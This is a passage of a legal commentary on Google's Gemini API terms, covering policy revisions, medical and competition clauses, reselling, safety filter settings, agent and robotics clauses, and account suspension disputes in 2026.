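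The exceptions also changed. Under the 2023 policy, the ban on sexually explicit content didn't apply to scientific, educational, documentary or artistic work. Google may now make exceptions to any part of the policy on those grounds, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. The change helps a historian who needs examples of extremist propaganda. But the maker of a sex education app is arguably worse off, because an exemption that used to be automatic now depends on Google's discretion, and the policy doesn't explain how to ask for it.

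The revision took effect the day Google announced it, without the 30 days' notice that the API Terms seem to require. The lack of notice probably harmed few developers, since the clearest changes loosened the rules.

### A comparison with other companies

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five AI companies as of November 2025 and sorts their prohibitions and requirements into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7.

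These scores depend partly on the method. The researchers started with Anthropic's terms, which they considered the most comprehensive, and took their categories from Anthropic and OpenAI, so those two companies' top scores are unsurprising. They assessed Google mainly on its general policy.

Davidson and colleagues left Google blank on critical infrastructure, computer systems, weapons, privacy, and surveillance and law enforcement. At least two of these blanks look wrong. The policy bans malware and disruption of other people's "infrastructure or services", and it bans violations of privacy, including the use of biometrics without legally required consent. The ban on tracking people, which they mention themselves, also covers part of surveillance. A fairer count for Google would be 12 or 13. The policy does omit weapons, although its bans on inciting violence and on instructions for obtaining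 illegal or regulated goods would cover many cases.

The researchers' complaint that Google's rules are scattered is better founded. They found separate terms for the Gemini API, Google's APIs in general, and generative AI, and had trouble telling which terms applied to what. For example, a developer who read only the Prohibited Use Policy would miss the ban on medical advice.

Davidson and colleagues also worried that such terms prevent independent researchers from testing whether people can get around a model's safeguards. They proposed a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Google may grant a scientific exception to the policy's ban on circumventing safety filters, but the Additional Terms also ban bypassing safety features, with no exceptions. A university team could therefore have Google's permission under the policy and still breach the contract,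 unless Google waived both rules.

### Medical uses

Google has kept the same medical clause since August 2023. It bars developers from using Gemini in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in any way that a medical device regulator oversees or has to approve.

The rule on medical advice is much stricter than the one on legal and financial matters, where Google only tells developers not to rely on Gemini for professional advice. Developers may therefore build an app that explains tenancy law, but not one that recommends a painkiller. By March 2026, Google had added mental health to the list of topics on which developers shouldn't rely on Gemini. Some apps about stress or sleep are still allowed, but a chatbot that recommends a treatment for depression is giving medical advice in the ordinary sense.

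A doctor's supervision doesn't make the use permissible, because a doctor who uses Gemini to treat patients is using it in clinical practice, which the terms prohibit. By contrast, according to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic treats healthcare as a high-risk use that requires human oversight and disclosure, and it announced a product for the sector in January 2026.

Administrative work is harder to classify. Suppose a US clinic wants Gemini to write appointment reminders. These contain no medical advice, and "clinical practice" more naturally means treating patients than running an office. But the API Terms also bar healthcare providers covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, from sending protected health information to Google without Google's written consent. A reminder with a patient's name and the type of appointment would probably contain such information, so the clinic should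 get that consent first.

### Competing models

In August 2023, Google barred developers from using its APIs to develop models that compete with the PaLM API or MakerSuite. It later updated the product names, and on 2 May 2024 it widened the clause to cover models that compete with "the Services", which include any other Google developer service under the same terms.

The clause still covers only models, while Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service*, which cover a related developer tool, bar competing "models or products". Under the Gemini API terms, a developer may build a word processor that competes with Google Docs, as long as she doesn't train a competing model. The API Terms also expressly allow Google to develop products that compete with hers.

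Google doesn't define "compete", which leaves developers to work out cases like these:

- **A spam classifier.** A developer has Gemini label 10,000 e-mails and trains a small model on the labels. She no longer needs Gemini to sort her mail, so the classifier has replaced it for one task. But if that were enough, almost any model would compete with Gemini, and the word "compete" would limit nothing. In its general generative AI terms of 2023, Google barred people from developing machine learning models at all, so it could have written a wider ban here too. The classifier is probably allowed.
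- **A general chatbot.** A company trains a chatbot on Gemini's answers, a technique called distillation, and offers it to developers. This is the clearest breach, and giving the chatbot away wouldn't help, because a free model can still draw customers from Google. It is less clear what happens if the company uses the chatbot only internally. It isn't selling anything, but it might otherwise have paid for Gemini.
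- **A research dataset.** A political scientist publishes 50,000 of Gemini's answers so that others can study them for bias. She isn't developing a model, but Google makes developers responsible for the use of generated content by "anyone you share it with". If a start-up trains a rival chatbot on her dataset, Google could try to hold her responsible. Publishing conversations formatted for training would be riskier than publishing answers to a bias test.

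The API Terms further complicate the dataset case by forbidding developers from permanently copying or distributing content returned by an API without permission from the content's owner. Applied literally, this would rule out most publishing of Gemini's output. It fits poorly with the Additional Terms, in which Google says it won't claim ownership of generated content and clearly expects developers to share it. The Additional Terms should prevail on that point.

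Google forbids developers to train models on answers that draw on Google Search or on data from Google Maps, even if the resulting model doesn't compete with anything. The spam classifier would break this rule if its developer had used Search grounding to produce the labels.

Google has broadened its ban on copying Gemini itself. Until at least May 2024, the ban covered attempts to extract or replicate "the underlying models", such as their parameter weights (the numbers a model learns in training). By 20 May 2025, Google had extended it to reverse engineering and to "any component of the Services", including data. Under the old wording, someone who tried to reconstruct a safety filter's rules could have argued that a filter isn't a model, but that argument no longer works because the ban now covers any component.

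### Whether Google could enforce the competition clause

In the dataset case, Google would have difficulty suing the start-up. A contract generally binds only those who accept it, and the start-up may never have used Gemini. Google also can't easily claim that the start-up took its property, because Google has declined to claim ownership of the answers.

A developer who accepted the terms is in a weaker position, but could still challenge the clause. The API Terms specify California law, which voids many agreements that keep people out of a lawful business, though the state's courts are more tolerant of reasonable restrictions between companies. Under the Google API Terms, the rest of the contract survives if a court strikes out one term, and either side may seek an injunction.

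Google may also have trouble finding breaches of the competition clause, because it has promised to search its logs of paid prompts only for breaches of the Prohibited Use Policy, which doesn't include that clause. It could still notice suspicious volumes in its usage data, which the promise doesn't cover, or argue that large-scale copying of answers is "abuse" of its services, which the policy forbids.

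Google can stop a developer without winning in court, because it can end anyone's access for any reason. The vague wording is therefore a bigger problem for the maker of the spam classifier than it would seem from her legal position.

### Reselling access

Until May 2024, Google banned developers from using the Gemini API to power another API and required them to offer their services "directly to end users". A company that sold review summaries to online shops through its own API would have broken these rules. It may now sell them this way, because summarising reviews is substantially different from what the Gemini API offers.

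A router, a service that forwards each prompt to whichever company's model is cheapest, is riskier. It adds a choice of models, but a customer whose prompt goes to Gemini gets much the same service as Google's own API provides, and the API Terms forbid developers from offering such a service to third parties.

Some apps avoid reselling by asking each customer for their own Gemini API key, but Google requires developers to keep their keys confidential and to discourage other API Clients from using them. A program that stores the key on the customer's computer is easier to defend under that rule than a website that collects keys on its server.

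### Safety settings and AI Studio's filter

Developers can adjust some of Gemini's safety filters. From August 2023 until at least May 2025, Google told them to lower the settings only "if necessary and appropriate" for their use case. The current terms make them responsible for determining "the necessary and appropriate safety settings and factuality tools".

The old wording treated Google's default filter settings as the normal choice. Developers can now also be at fault for leaving them unchanged. An editing tool for crime novels may need a weaker violence filter, while a discussion app for people in distress may need filters stronger than the default. If that app shows someone a harmful answer, keeping the default settings is not enough of a defense for its developer.

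Google can review apps that use weaker safety settings. In August 2023, it announced that such apps "will be" subject to its review and approval once the APIs left limited availability. By May 2024, Google had changed "will be" to "may be". The terms don't explain how developers would apply for approval or whether they could launch an app while they waited.

Developers may not bypass the filters, for example by manipulating the model into ignoring its rules. Choosing a lower setting that Google offers presumably doesn't count as bypassing them.

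In the March 2026 forum thread where users also discovered the consumer-use clause, people complained that AI Studio's filter was erasing whole answers. They attributed to Logan Kilpatrick a remark that the tool is meant for programming. That might explain why Google wouldn't adapt the filter to fiction, but not why the filter would erase an entire answer.

The users had little basis for a claim under the contract. In the API Terms, Google reserves the right to remove or refuse to display content, and it makes no commitment about the reliability of its APIs. Developers are therefore responsible for choosing suitable settings, with no guarantee that the filters will keep working the same way.

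### Agents and robots

Between May 2025 and March 2026, Google added a clause on agentic services, including the Computer Use API, which lets a model operate a computer. The clause makes developers "solely responsible" for what such a service does. They must decide whether it suits the task, which data and systems it may access, and how much supervision it needs.

Developers also may not "automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation". If an agent that orders office supplies asks for approval before it pays, a script that always answers yes would clearly break this rule. A setting that lets the office manager approve all orders under $20 in advance is more sensible, because a person has made a decision. Read strictly, though, the clause also forbids this setting, since it still answers the individual requests automatically.

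If a developer's agent orders 400 chairs instead of four, the developer is unlikely to recover the money from Google. As far as the law allows, Google excludes liability for financial losses and limits its total liability to what the developer paid for the API in the previous six months, which is nothing for someone on the free quota.

A clause added in the same period covers models that can control robotic hardware. Google warns that it hasn't tested these models with every kind of robot and that they may behave unpredictably. Developers use them at their own risk and may not use them for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

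A robot arm that sorts socks in a warehouse is probably allowed, but one that hands instruments to a surgeon is not. A robot that carries laundry through a hospital is harder to classify, because its work isn't safety-critical in itself but it operates in a healthcare setting and could knock over a patient. The API Terms add to the doubt, since they have long barred any use in which a failure could lead to personal injury. Taken literally, that would exclude almost any robot strong enough to hurt someone, including many that the newer clause seems to allow.

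### Suspension and the wider Google account

The API Terms let Google monitor how developers use its APIs and use their apps to check for problems. Google can suspend a developer's access without notice if it reasonably believes the developer has broken the terms. Neither the API Terms nor the Additional Terms give the developer a right to appeal.

Google describes a gentler procedure on a help page with the same name as its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, notifies people of confirmed violations, and lets them appeal if it restricts their account. As of July 2026, Google also warned on the page that repeated violations could lead to restrictions on a person's Google account, which for many people includes their e-mail, photos and log-ins for other services.

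Earlier in 2026, Google cut off users who connected OpenClaw, an outside AI agent, to Antigravity, Google's coding app. Several users reported losing access to their Google accounts, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users*.

On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. Sharma (2026) reported in *A Google account ban just went viral* that he had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity. Millions of people saw the post, and many developers said they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts. Google restored Noah's account within a day.

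Google said the lock on Noah's account was a false positive from its security systems, unrelated to his use of AI. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) reports that the account had been inactive for some time before Noah activated a gifted trial on it. Google added that its "standard approach" to Antigravity or Gemini users who break its policies is to warn them first and then disable only the service concerned.

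On 1 December, Google added a similar promise to Antigravity's terms. Users who violate the terms may now lose access to Antigravity, which they can appeal, but the violation will have "no impact on your broader Google account" (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*).

Neither the API Terms nor the Additional Terms contain such a promise. The suspension clause in the API Terms covers only access to the APIs, so it doesn't by itself allow Google to close a developer's Gmail account. But the same terms also say that Google terminates the accounts of repeat copyright infringers, and the help page allowed for wider restrictions. The November statement may cover API developers, since it mentions "Gemini users", but Google can abandon a standard approach more easily than a contract term.

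Even Antigravity's new term wouldn't have protected Noah, because Google locked his account on suspicion of fraud or hijacking, not for breaking Antigravity's rules. Some developers suggested opening a separate Google account for Gemini, which would limit what they could lose but might not prevent a lock. Noah's was a secondary account, and Google alleged in its notice that it had been used with multiple other accounts to violate Google's policies.
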